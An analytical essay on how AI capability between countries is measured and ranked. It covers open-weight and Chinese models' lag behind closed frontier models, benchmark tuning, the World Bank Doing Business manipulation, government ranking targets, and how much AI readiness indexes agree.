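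The post uses a simpler method than item response theory. On each of 17 benchmarks, it sets a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when the first closed model passed each threshold to when the first open model did. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

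The newest results cover Chinese models from the middle of the year. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about level overall with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber skills it was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute made its own cyber estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry placed GLM-5.3, released in August, on a cyber version of Epoch's index.

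| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and US models, general | 7 on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | 8 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight models, general | 4 on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 |
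| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 |

The estimates range from four to ten months and differ on the trend. UK AISI measured a lag in cyber capabilities of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. In the LessWrong analysis, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

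A lag in months can also hide a widening gap in capability. The two are linked by

lag in months ≈ gap in points / points gained per month

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for Chinese models in early 2026 corresponds to an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, also differ by roughly 8 points. A lag of only four months suggests that the frontier was rising faster than before, or that a few large jumps came close together. If American progress speeds up, the gap in points will grow even if the Chinese lag stays at four months.

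When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. If that still holds, the 8-point gap means the leading closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open ones can.

### Models left out

All these estimates date a model from its release, but developers finish models before they release them. If American companies wait u months between finishing a model and releasing it, and Chinese companies wait c months, then

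lag in development = lag in release + u − c

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Alibaba's July model scored within two points of o3 on Epoch's index, about three months after o3's release but seven months after its announcement. If American laboratories hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese ones do, the published lags are too short. Outsiders don't know how long most models were held back, so the size of any error is unknown.

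Including unreleased models affects the gap in points more than the lag in time. CAISI's chart of April's results covered only publicly released models, but the caption of its July chart doesn't state that limit, and the July results include Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That model scored 57% on a test of writing software exploits, against 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Adding a stronger American model widens the gap in points but may not change the lag, which measures how long ago American models reached the Chinese model's level.

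Some released models are missing too. Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks before it scores a model, and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 appear in its 2025 data without a score, presumably for this reason. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 by downloading them and running them on its own servers, which it could not do with a closed model such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Estimates based on open-weight models therefore overstate China's lag if its best model is closed.

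### Tests that wear out

A benchmark saturates when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, and Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. A saturated test cannot show a gap between those models even if there is one. In CAISI's April comparison, every model scored at least 90% on the three mathematics tests. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three, although Opus 4.6 was about 200 points ahead in the overall score, where mathematics still had a fifth of the weight.

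When evaluators replace worn-out tests, the comparison changes. CAISI used 16 benchmarks for its spring estimate and 15 for its July one. The spring set covered five areas, including abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 did badly. The July results for GLM-5.2 leave out abstract reasoning and include a new exploit-writing test.

This makes the apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months to six hard to trust. In the July results, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven tests of software, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 was ahead by seven points on the hacking challenges, where CAISI had estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. Yet CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5. GLM-5.2's better hacking score may explain part of that difference, but the new mix of tests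 probably explains some of it too.

Epoch AI handles the replacement of benchmarks better because it fits old and new ones together on one scale, much as PISA links its rounds through repeated questions. However, past scores change whenever new data arrive. o3 has 146.8 points in one of Epoch AI's published tables and 147.1 in another. These changes are small next to an 8-point gap, but they can affect which month a model counts as matching.

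The comparison also depends on what the tests measure. Arena voters mostly judge single answers in a chat, where a pleasant style can win votes and a subtle mistake can go unnoticed. Mistakes matter more in long tasks, because an agent that goes wrong early may never recover. A comment under the LessWrong post reports that METR measured Moonshot's Kimi K2 of November 2025 at 58 minutes, meaning that the model completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. This put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model more than eight months older. An Arena gap of 56 to 44 can therefore exist alongside a large gap in the work that companies want agents to do, so a claim of "near parity" based on Arena applies only to chat.

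### Tuning to public tests

A developer that wants to rank well can train its models on questions like those in public benchmarks, or fail to filter the benchmark questions out of the training data. DeepSeek's own claims suggest how much this matters. By its figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's tests showed a lag of eight months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

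Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. But on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, below the 60% that the older Opus 4.6 had scored in April. Moonshot made a similar claim for Kimi K3, released in July, comparing it with the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of the newest frontier models.

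The LessWrong analysis supports this, finding a lag nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. It suggests that developers of open models may train towards the public tests, and predicts an even longer lag on real work.

Tuning cannot explain the whole difference. Public and private tests also cover different skills. All three of the post's reasoning benchmarks are private, while DeepSeek V4's worst result against GPT-5.5 was on public hacking challenges. Testers who want to protect private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run the models badly. American companies have had their own advantages, such as OpenAI's access to part of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, which would make the Chinese lag look longer than it is. Settings affect scores too. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests until CAISI used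 the prompt that Z.ai recommends.

CAISI, which the government has since renamed, also has an interest in the answer. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing "adversary" systems and working towards American dominance of international standards among its tasks. But its results do not look slanted. Its four-month estimate for GLM-5.2's cyber skills is at the bottom of the range that the British institute found, which is the end more favourable to China.

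Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, but it concedes that tuning can still inflate some models' scores. It also began publishing reviews of benchmark quality in October 2026 (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Until such checks are common, a lag measured on private tests deserves more trust than one measured on public tests, and a developer's own comparison deserves the least.

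### What the best model does not show

The quality of a country's best model is a poor guide to how many people use its AI. Stewart reports annualised revenue of about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, together earn about $11 billion from AI, roughly a tenth of the two American companies' combined revenue. Revenue understates the use of Chinese models, because anyone can download many of them without paying, but the tenfold difference still suggests a much wider gap than the six-month lag between the countries' best models.

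Models trained with very different amounts of computing power can also score similarly. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 33 times as much computation as training Qwen3-Max, yet the two models' scores were only about two points apart. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) remarks that American companies have far more resources but cannot seem to pull away in capability. This could mean that Chinese developers are more efficient or that American developers have more room to grow, and comparing models' scores cannot settle which. The comparison also leaves out how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run.

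Even deciding whether a model is American takes some judgement. Epoch AI writes that the United States developed every frontier model since 2023, but its data list Gemini 3 Pro, the highest scorer of late 2025, under both the United States and the United Kingdom, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. The United Kingdom would share first place under a rule that gives each listed country full credit.

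Comparing countries by their best models leaves out most countries behind the first two. Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, a level that American models had passed about eight months earlier. Its confidence interval is more than 11 points wide, so the lag could be much longer or shorter, but France can at least be placed on the scale. Most of the 195 countries in the Oxford index have no model to place on it. Their hospitals and tax offices use models from abroad, and a ministry in Nairobi with the chips to run GLM-5.2 can download it as easily as one in Beijing.

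## Rankings as government targets

Any government can try to raise its country's place in an index, though few can quickly change how their country does in a comparison of frontier models. The best-documented example of what can result comes from outside AI. From 2003 to 2019, the World Bank published Doing Business, which ranked economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. The Bank announced the end of the series on 16 September 2021, the day it released the results of an inquiry into how its staff had altered the data (World Bank, 2021).

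### How China kept its 78th place

The bank had hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Their findings are in Machen, Jones and colleagues' *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021).

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. From May 2017, senior Chinese officials complained to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that this did not reflect their reforms. Kim replied that the way to rise was to reform further, which he said he told every country that complained. At the time, the bank was negotiating a capital increase with its member governments, and China's support mattered.

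In October the Doing Business team calculated that China would fall to 85th in the next edition. China had improved in absolute terms, but countries with similar scores had improved more. Over the following days Kim's aides, the bank's chief executive Kristalina Georgieva and the report's managers considered several ways to prevent the drop.

| Option | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
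| Publish the data as calculated | 85 | A manager had already cleared it for printing |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Georgieva rejected it for political reasons |
| Add Macao's data as well | – | The team had no data for Macao |
| Use only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's data | Above 85 | Other countries would have risen too |
| Change three data points | 78 | The bank published this version |

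For the last option, a few managers looked for data points that were open to a "reasonable question" and that they could change with the least damage elsewhere. They chose one each on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. On credit, the team had given China only part of the available points for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had one like it, so the managers could give China more points without changing any other country's score.

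The three changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places. Each change was hard to detect from outside, because an expert could have defended either the old or the new score for the Chinese law. Any index in which experts score laws contains scores that are similarly open to judgement.

### Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and the end of the report

Two years later the pressure came from inside the bank, over the list of most improved countries. The draft for the 2020 edition had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who by then oversaw it, told the team to find a way to move Jordan off the top. He sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms, and when the data proved correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It added a point for the treatment of debts and shortened its estimate of the time firms needed to comply with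 a new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so its data changed as well, though its rank did not.

Djankov doubted that Azerbaijan's reforms were real and had the team leave three of them out, although an internal check had confirmed most of the country's data. As a result, Azerbaijan lost nearly two points and its place on the list.

Machen and colleagues suggest possible motives for favouring Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government had bought advice from the bank, some of it on subjects that Doing Business scored, and first place would have shown that the advice worked. Djankov had also predicted Saudi gains in a speech in the country that January. The lawyers found no proof that anyone had sold a rank, but warned that paid advice could give the impression of a "pay-to-play scheme".

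Individual responsibility remains disputed. Georgieva (2021), by then head of the IMF, wrote on the day the inquiry's findings were published that she disagreed "fundamentally" with those about her. The following month, the IMF's board expressed full confidence in her and said its own review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (Kurtenbach, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, 2021). The data changes are better established than the motives, because the World Bank (2020) had published corrections for all four countries nine months before the inquiry reported.

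The inquiry does not accuse any government of misconduct, and describes officials' interest in their ranks as often "keen and legitimate". According to the inquiry, Chinese officials complained, and people at the bank who needed China's goodwill acted on the complaints. Employees went along because they feared for their jobs and had few written rules to point to. For example, staff believed that a change of method should never take effect in the year the bank announced it, but none of them could produce a written version of the rule.

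### A successor without a total

The bank's replacement, Business Ready, started in 2024 with 50 economies. Norman Loayza, the director in charge, said in Inquirer's *World Bank set to launch more robust, transparent business climate rankings* that the old report's main failure was that its data integrity "was compromised". The new rules respond to what the lawyers found, according to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The bank publishes the detailed data and the tools to recalculate every result, and its software records who changes what. Governments may fill in the questionnaires, but the bank uses their answers only to check those of three to five private experts per subject. The bank scores each country on three pillars and ten topics and sorts countries into fifths on each, but gives no overall score.

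Governments and journalists have ranked countries using the World Bank's Business Ready reports, although the bank publishes no overall ranking. Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, a Reuters report on the first edition, listed Hungary, Estonia and Singapore in the "top spots". The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026) reported that the head of the Philippine agency against red tape had announced a 53rd place overall in the second edition, which covered 101 economies. Somebody must have combined the pillar scores to produce that rank. AzRanking's *World Bank’s Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan’s financial services* converted a topic score of 87.2 into first place among 101 countries. Asia Times relays the criticism that the new report is only a more fragmented ranking system. That is partly fair,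 but a government that wants a better overall place now has to argue about many separate figures, each of which outsiders can check.

### Rank targets in AI strategies

Governments began writing ranks into their AI plans while Doing Business was collapsing. Saudi Arabia's strategy for data and AI, launched in 2020, set the goals of joining the "top 15 countries globally in AI" and the top ten of the Open Data Index. Levy Yeyati quotes the strategy and dates it to 2024, but Holland Michel was already quoting from it in April 2023. Türkiye's strategy for 2021–2025 called for a place among the top 20 countries in international AI indices. Vietnam's strategy of January 2021 set regional and world ranking targets for 2025 and 2030. South Korean governments have promised to make the country one of the top three AI powers. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation wants the country to be in the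 top three for AI adoption in the public sector.

The table compares these goals with the corrected 2025 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, although the governments did not commit to that index.

| Country | Target | Place in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Top 15 in AI | 15 |
| Türkiye | Top 20 in international AI indices by 2025 | 53 |
| Vietnam | Top 60 in the world and top 5 in ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, by 2025; top 50 and top 4 by 2030 | 45, and 5th in ASEAN |
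| South Korea | Top three AI powers | 5 |
| Ukraine | Top three for AI adoption in the public sector | 41, and 27th on the Adoption pillar |

Saudi Arabia has reached its goal on this index, a quarter of a point ahead of Israel in 16th place. Vietnam is fifth in ASEAN, about a tenth of a point ahead of Indonesia. Both margins are calculated with the pillar weights that reproduce the index's published totals, and both are smaller than the errors Oxford Insights corrected in January. Türkiye missed its goal more clearly. The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* gives its score as 58.91, nearly 11 points below Austria in 20th place.

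A target that doesn't name an index is also easy to declare met, because a minister can choose among rankings each year. South Korea, for example, is fifth in the readiness index, fourth in the latest release of Stanford's vibrancy tool and third in Stanford's count of notable AI models.

Governments can set absolute targets instead of aiming for a rank. Egypt's national strategy aims for more than 250 AI companies and 30,000 AI professionals by 2030, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. These targets have their own problems of definition, but Egypt can meet them regardless of what other countries do.

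### South Korea's missing models

Stanford's count of notable AI models mattered to South Korea even when it was unflattering. The 2024 AI Index Report listed no Korean models. When the next edition listed one, LG's EXAONE 3.5, The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'* (2025) called the listing a partial redemption after a "humiliating" zero.

The 2026 edition appeared on 13 April and credited South Korea with five notable models released in 2025. The Ministry of Science and ICT publicised the result the same day, according to The Korea Times's *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026). Ten days later the ministry said that the report had omissions and that it had asked Stanford for further verification. The count was "set to be corrected" to eight, according to DigitalToday (2026). LG built four of the eight, and Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud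 built one each. Five of the eight came from a government programme to develop home-grown foundation models, and these were all the models in the programme, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026).

Both articles rely on the ministry and describe a revision that has not yet been made. The revision would leave South Korea third, far behind the United States with 50 models and China with 30, so in practice it would affect South Korea's lead over fourth place. It would also give the ministry evidence that its own programme works.

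The request looks legitimate. The ministry named the models, and anyone can check whether they exist and when their developers released them. Deciding whether each one is "notable" takes more judgement. Epoch AI, which has supplied Stanford's model data, applies criteria such as a record result on a benchmark, many citations or wide use.

Correcting one country's figure on request can still bias a ranking. If the ministry is right, Stanford had found five of eight Korean models, or 63%. If it had found the same share of Chinese and American models, the true totals would be 48 and 80 instead of 30 and 50. There is no evidence that it missed as large a share elsewhere, and the best-known developers are probably the hardest to overlook. But the list may well omit models from smaller countries too, and Stanford will add them only if those countries' ministries check the list and complain.

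### Announcing the 2025 readiness ranks

Many governments had good results in the 2025 readiness index. Oxford Insights changed the question the index was meant to answer and nearly all of its structure that year, but none of the accounts used for this table mentions these changes.

| Country | 2024 rank | Rank announced | Corrected rank | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 54 | 40 | 41 | A new AI centre, an AI assistant for public services, a testing scheme |
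| Egypt | 65 | 51 | 52 | Its policy framework and second national strategy |
| Kazakhstan | 76 | 60 | 58 | A first AI law and a ministry for AI |
| Cambodia | 145 | 118 | 118 | Digital infrastructure, skills, policies and legal documents |

The Cambodian figures come from Chea (2026), *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index*, and the Kazakh explanation comes from Digital Watch. Saudi Arabia came first in its region. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* reports that an official of the country's data and AI authority credited a "deliberate whole-of-government approach" and the national strategy.

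Some of these explanations may be right, since they cite real developments such as a law and Ukraine's assistant, which answers real requests. But the new method alone could have produced a rise of 14 places. Oxford Insights, which made the same comparison in its report, has not published 2024 ranks under that method.

Egypt's announcement reported a 14-place rise on a score increase of only 1.9 points, from 55.6 to 57.5, and the two scores are on different scales. Ukraine's ministry cited a "record" 99.63% for the digitalisation of government services. In the corrected index, 99.63 is Estonia's score on the Public Sector Adoption pillar, while Ukraine's is 80.24. The ministry may have been quoting one component of the pillar, in which case the match is a coincidence, but a reader would take the figure for Ukraine's result on public services.

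Cambodia's ministry went further and predicted that the country's rank will improve once it opens a national data centre and releases an open-source language model in Khmer. Both could be useful to Cambodians, but in its statement the ministry treats the rank as a result it can plan for.

### Real reform

The strongest evidence that rankings can improve policy comes from outside AI. In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which grades other governments. Countries were more likely to criminalise trafficking once the report covered them, and being on its watch list also made this more likely. With Rush Doshi, they examined Doing Business in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) and found that governments changed their regulations in response to the public ranks, and that some reorganised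 their bureaucracies to do so. They argue that rankings work through reputation, because officials worry about how investors, voters and their counterparts abroad will see a low rank, and the comparison is repeated every year.

This is a serious argument for publishing rankings, because the World Bank had no power to order any of these reforms. Germany's response to its first PISA results suggests that the effect can last. But these studies mostly track laws and regulations, which are also what the publishers grade. A ban on trafficking is a real change, but it does not by itself show that fewer people are trafficked.

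India, one of the cases Doshi, Kelley and Simmons describe, shows how hard it is to tell whether a country's rank rose because of reform or because the ranking's method changed. Its government ran a campaign across several ministries, and the country rose from 142nd in Doing Business in 2014 to 63rd in 2019. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argued in 2018 that changes in the World Bank's method, not reform, explained India's recent rise. India did carry out reforms, but its rank was poor evidence of how much they had achieved.

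In its announcement, the Philippine agency also reported registration times, which are better evidence because they can be interpreted without comparing countries. Registering a domestic company reportedly took about 53 days in 2025, down from 75 the year before, and the time for foreign companies fell from about 106 days to 77.5. However, the bank bases such figures on a few experts' estimates, so part of the fall could come from different people answering.

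In AI, the South Korean models are the clearest candidate for real improvement, because the country went from no notable models to eight over two reports and companies had to build them. The ranking is only suspected of causing this, since the government had other reasons to want home-grown models, including dependence on American and Chinese ones. The count may also have affected how the programme was organised, since five companies that each build a large model add five to the total, while one company with the whole budget might build a better model but add only one.

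### Producing what the index counts

Governments can also raise their scores by producing documents and setting up institutions, and this still works in the 2025 readiness index. If Egypt had scored 50 instead of 100 on the Policy Capacity pillar, its overall score would have been five points lower and it would have ranked about 64th, one place above its 2024 rank.

Iida and colleagues connect Jamaica's rise of 23 places with the AI strategy it published in 2025. Jamaica scores 50 on the Policy Capacity pillar. If it scored 23, as Trinidad and Tobago does, it would rank about 107th, so the pillar could account for around eight of the 23 places Jamaica gained.

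Intent is much harder to prove. Levy Yeyati writes that several Latin American countries published strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in indexes such as Oxford's, even where the budgets were negligible. He presents this as anecdotal and names no country. The dates weaken his other examples. He suggests that the United Arab Emirates set up AI ministries partly to climb innovation rankings. The country appointed its AI minister in 2017, when the first readiness index covered only OECD members and so excluded it, though the appointment could still have been aimed at general innovation rankings. He also writes that high scores in the IMF and AGILE indexes reinforced the European Union's ambition to regulate AI, but the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, about three years before either index appeared.

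A strategy written for an index can still be useful. Officials who have to name priorities and a responsible ministry may later fund those priorities. Ethiopia, for example, has set aside about $7.7 million for AI. ITIF, a Washington think tank, warns in its *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) that strategies do "not automatically translate into real-world impact". Its index looks at how public servants use AI in their daily work and what support they get, so a government would find it harder to raise its score by publishing another document.

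### Lobbying the publisher

Governments lobby ranking publishers openly, and in two of the cases above the publisher responded. South Korea's ministry asked for a recount and says it will get one. Chinese officials asked for a better place in Doing Business, and the bank's managers altered the data. Both governments thought the ranking undervalued them. The publisher could check South Korea's complaint against a public list of released models, but the points for China's loan law depended on a private judgement made under pressure.

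There is no comparable evidence that the publisher of an AI ranking has changed a score as a favour. The January correction to the readiness index looks much more like a fix for a data error than a deal. But the conditions that worried the World Bank's lawyers exist here too, because Oxford Insights advises many of the governments it ranks.

Oxford Insights has requested evidence from governments for the 2026 edition of its Government AI Readiness Index, and that evidence could affect their scores. The World Bank is stricter with Business Ready, where a government's answers can prompt the experts to look again but cannot enter the score directly. Oxford Insights may have to rely more on government submissions, since few independent experts know what AI a ministry in Phnom Penh is running. If it published the submissions next to the scores they affected, outsiders could at least see which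 countries had supplied their own evidence.

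## Whether the rankings agree and whether they predict anything

A government that dislikes its place in one AI ranking can often find a better one in another. Estonia is 5th in the IMF's AI Preparedness Index but 32nd of 36 countries in Stanford's vibrancy tool. India is 4th in Stanford's tool and 65th in the IMF's index. These rankings come from Levy Yeyati's comparison of seven indexes, which was designed to measure how far they agree. Even indexes that agree may not predict anything, because they can all be wrong.

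### Seven indexes side by side

Levy Yeyati compared the indexes from Oxford Insights, the IMF, Tortoise and Stanford with three others. The OECD's Going Digital Toolkit covers digital technology in general, the Chinese-led AGILE index covers AI governance, and the Global Index on Responsible AI covers ethics and human rights. For each pair of indexes, he calculated the correlation between the scores of the countries that appeared in both. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

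The first five indexes have an average correlation of 0.47. He writes that the rankings sometimes agree no better than a coin flip, which is true of the worst pair but too harsh for the average. If scores follow a bell curve, two indexes put two randomly chosen countries in the same order with probability

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

| Indexes | Correlation | Chance of the same order |
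|---|---|---|
| Oxford and IMF | 0.93 | 88% |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 84% |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 | 76% |
| Oxford and AGILE | 0.50 | 67% |
| Average of the first five | 0.47 | 66% |
| Average of all seven | 0.33 | 61% |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 60% |
| Tortoise and OECD | 0.05 | 52% |
| Stanford and Responsible AI | −0.44 | 35% |

Five indexes make ten pairs and seven make 21, so the drop in the average from 0.47 to 0.33 means the eleven added pairs average only about 0.2.

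The two closest pairs of rankings each share an approach. Tortoise and Stanford mostly add up totals, such as papers and investment, while Oxford and the IMF mostly measure conditions that do not depend on a country's size. Income is more closely related to scores in the second pair. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per person and a marker for Latin America together explain 43% of the variation in IMF scores and 39% in Oxford's, but only 18% in Tortoise's and 3% in Stanford's. A country twice as rich as another scores about five points higher in Oxford's index and one point higher in Stanford's, where the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

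Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things, even in sections with the same label. Levy Yeyati argues that the disagreement goes deeper, because the research and innovation sections of six of the indexes correlate at only 0.58 on average. But Stanford's section counts papers, patents and models, while the IMF's includes tariffs, bank credit and the freedom of foreigners to visit. Those two correlate at 0.02, and there is no reason to expect a higher correlation.

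### Short lists, outliers and old editions

The spread in a country's ranks is easier to picture than a correlation, and more misleading.

| Country | Best place | Worst place | Places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4th of 36 (Stanford) | 65th of 174 (IMF) | 61 |
| China | 1st of 40 (AGILE) | 32nd of 138 (Responsible AI) | 31 |
| Estonia | 2nd of 44 (OECD) | 32nd of 36 (Stanford) | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 3rd of 36 (Stanford) | 15th of 44 (OECD) | 12 |
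| United States | 1st of 183 (Oxford) | 5th of 138 (Responsible AI) | 4 |

Relative to the length of each list, Estonia's rankings disagree more than India's, although India's spread of 61 places is twice as large. India's 65th place out of 174 is still in the top 38%, while Estonia ranks near the top of one list and near the bottom of another. Percentages can mislead too, because Stanford's 36 countries are mostly rich or large, and a country near the bottom of that list may be well above the world average. A fair comparison would rank only the countries that all seven indexes cover, and there can be at most 36 of those.

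Short lists also lower correlations. Let ρ be the correlation that two indexes would have across the whole world, and let u be the spread of scores on the short list as a fraction of the spread worldwide. The short list then shows

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Suppose the IMF's and Stanford's scores would correlate at 0.6 worldwide, and Stanford's 36 countries vary half as much as the world does on the IMF's index. The range-restriction formula then gives a correlation of 0.35 for those 36 countries, close to the 0.32 that Levy Yeyati found. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows that a correlation can be modest on a short list even if it is fairly strong worldwide. Levy Yeyati mentions differences in coverage as a possible cause but doesn't correct for them.

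One extreme country can have the opposite effect. The United States scores 100 in Tortoise's index, where the United Kingdom in 4th place scores 30, and 75 in Stanford's, where the United Kingdom in 3rd place scores 28. Suppose the scores of the other 35 countries in one index had no relation at all to their scores in the other, and the United States stood ten standard deviations above the rest in both, which is roughly its position in Stanford's. The correlation would then be

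r = k² / (n + k²) = 100 / (36 + 100) ≈ 0.74

where n is the number of countries and k the distance of the outlier. So a large part of the 0.88 between Tortoise and Stanford could come from their agreement that the United States is far ahead. Levy Yeyati correlated scores. Correlating ranks would have limited the effect.

The editions also differ in date, with the IMF's data from 2023, Tortoise's and Stanford's from 2024, and AGILE's and the OECD's from 2025. Levy Yeyati dates his Oxford figures to 2023, but he gives China's rank as 23rd, its place in the 2024 edition. Oxford Insights has since changed its question and most of its indicators, so the 0.93 applies to an earlier version of the index.

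His paper also lists no Latin American country in Stanford's tool, which covers Brazil and Mexico, and one chart note counts 306 countries outside Latin America in the Oxford index, more than there are in the world. The broad pattern of two camps probably holds despite these errors, because it fits what the indexes contain, but the second decimal place of his correlations is unreliable.

### The IMF's AI Preparedness Index

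The IMF's index covers 174 countries and measures how well an economy could absorb AI. Puerta Pereira lists its 28 indicators, which fall into four equally weighted dimensions. The IMF rescales the indicators, averages them within each dimension, then averages the dimensions into a score from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Internet users, fixed telephone lines, cost of access, postal reliability |
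| Human capital and labour-market policies | Years of schooling, science graduates, wage flexibility, social protection |
| Innovation and economic integration | Research spending, tariffs, bank credit, free movement of capital and people |
| Regulation and ethics | How well the law adapts to digital business, government effectiveness |

Only one indicator, on publications and patents in frontier technologies, concerns AI directly. The IMF included landlines and the post office because it wanted to know whether workers and firms could adapt, and general conditions affect that. The question about the law comes from a World Economic Forum survey. It is one of two or three indicators in its dimension, so it accounts for between a twelfth and an eighth of the total.

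On the IMF's index, the United States scores 0.77, Estonia 0.76, the United Kingdom 0.73, China 0.64 and India 0.49. These scores do not show that Estonia is almost level with the United States in AI, and few people would say that it is.

Neither shared data nor income would be enough to produce its 0.93 correlation with Oxford's index. Both indexes use online government services, government effectiveness, research spending and mobile subscriptions, but these four indicators carry only about a tenth of the weight in Oxford's 2024 structure. Income alone would produce a correlation of about 0.4, which is the product of 0.66 and 0.63, the approximate square roots of Levy Yeyati's regression figures.

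More likely, both indexes measure the same broad qualities with different indicators. Their infrastructure sections correlate at 0.92, and their governance and regulation sections at 0.85. This agreement is good evidence that both can identify countries with fast internet and competent officials, but weak evidence about AI, because neither index contained much about AI when Levy Yeyati compared them.

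### The 2019 list and what came after

A convincing test of prediction would be whether scores from an old edition help explain AI adoption several years later, measured with independent data, beyond what income already explains. A much simpler check is to compare an old top ten with current results.

The table starts with the ten highest-ranked governments in the 2019 edition of Oxford's index, by Miller and Stirling. The counts of notable models released in 2025 come from Stanford's 2026 report, as reported by The Next Web (2026) and Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*. The usage rates estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI and come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft's figure for Japan comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

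| Country | Readiness rank, 2019 | Notable models, 2025 | Share using AI, early 2026 | Usage rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | None listed | 63.4% | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 42.2% | 8 |
| Germany | 3 | None listed | 31.1% | 23 |
| United States | 4 | 50 | 31.3% | 21 |
| Finland | 5 | None listed | Below 30.2% | Below 25 |
| Sweden | 6 | None listed | 36.1% | 17 |
| Canada | 6 | 1 | 37.3% | 15 |
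| France | 8 | 1 | 47.8% | 5 |
| Denmark | 9 | None listed | 31.2% | 22 |
| Japan | 10 | None listed | 22.5% | 48 |

Six countries had notable models in 2025, and four of them were in the index's top ten in 2019. The other two were China, which had 30 models and ranked 20th in 2019, and South Korea, which had at least five. The ten largest economies in 2019 included all six except South Korea, so gross domestic product was a slightly better guide than the index.

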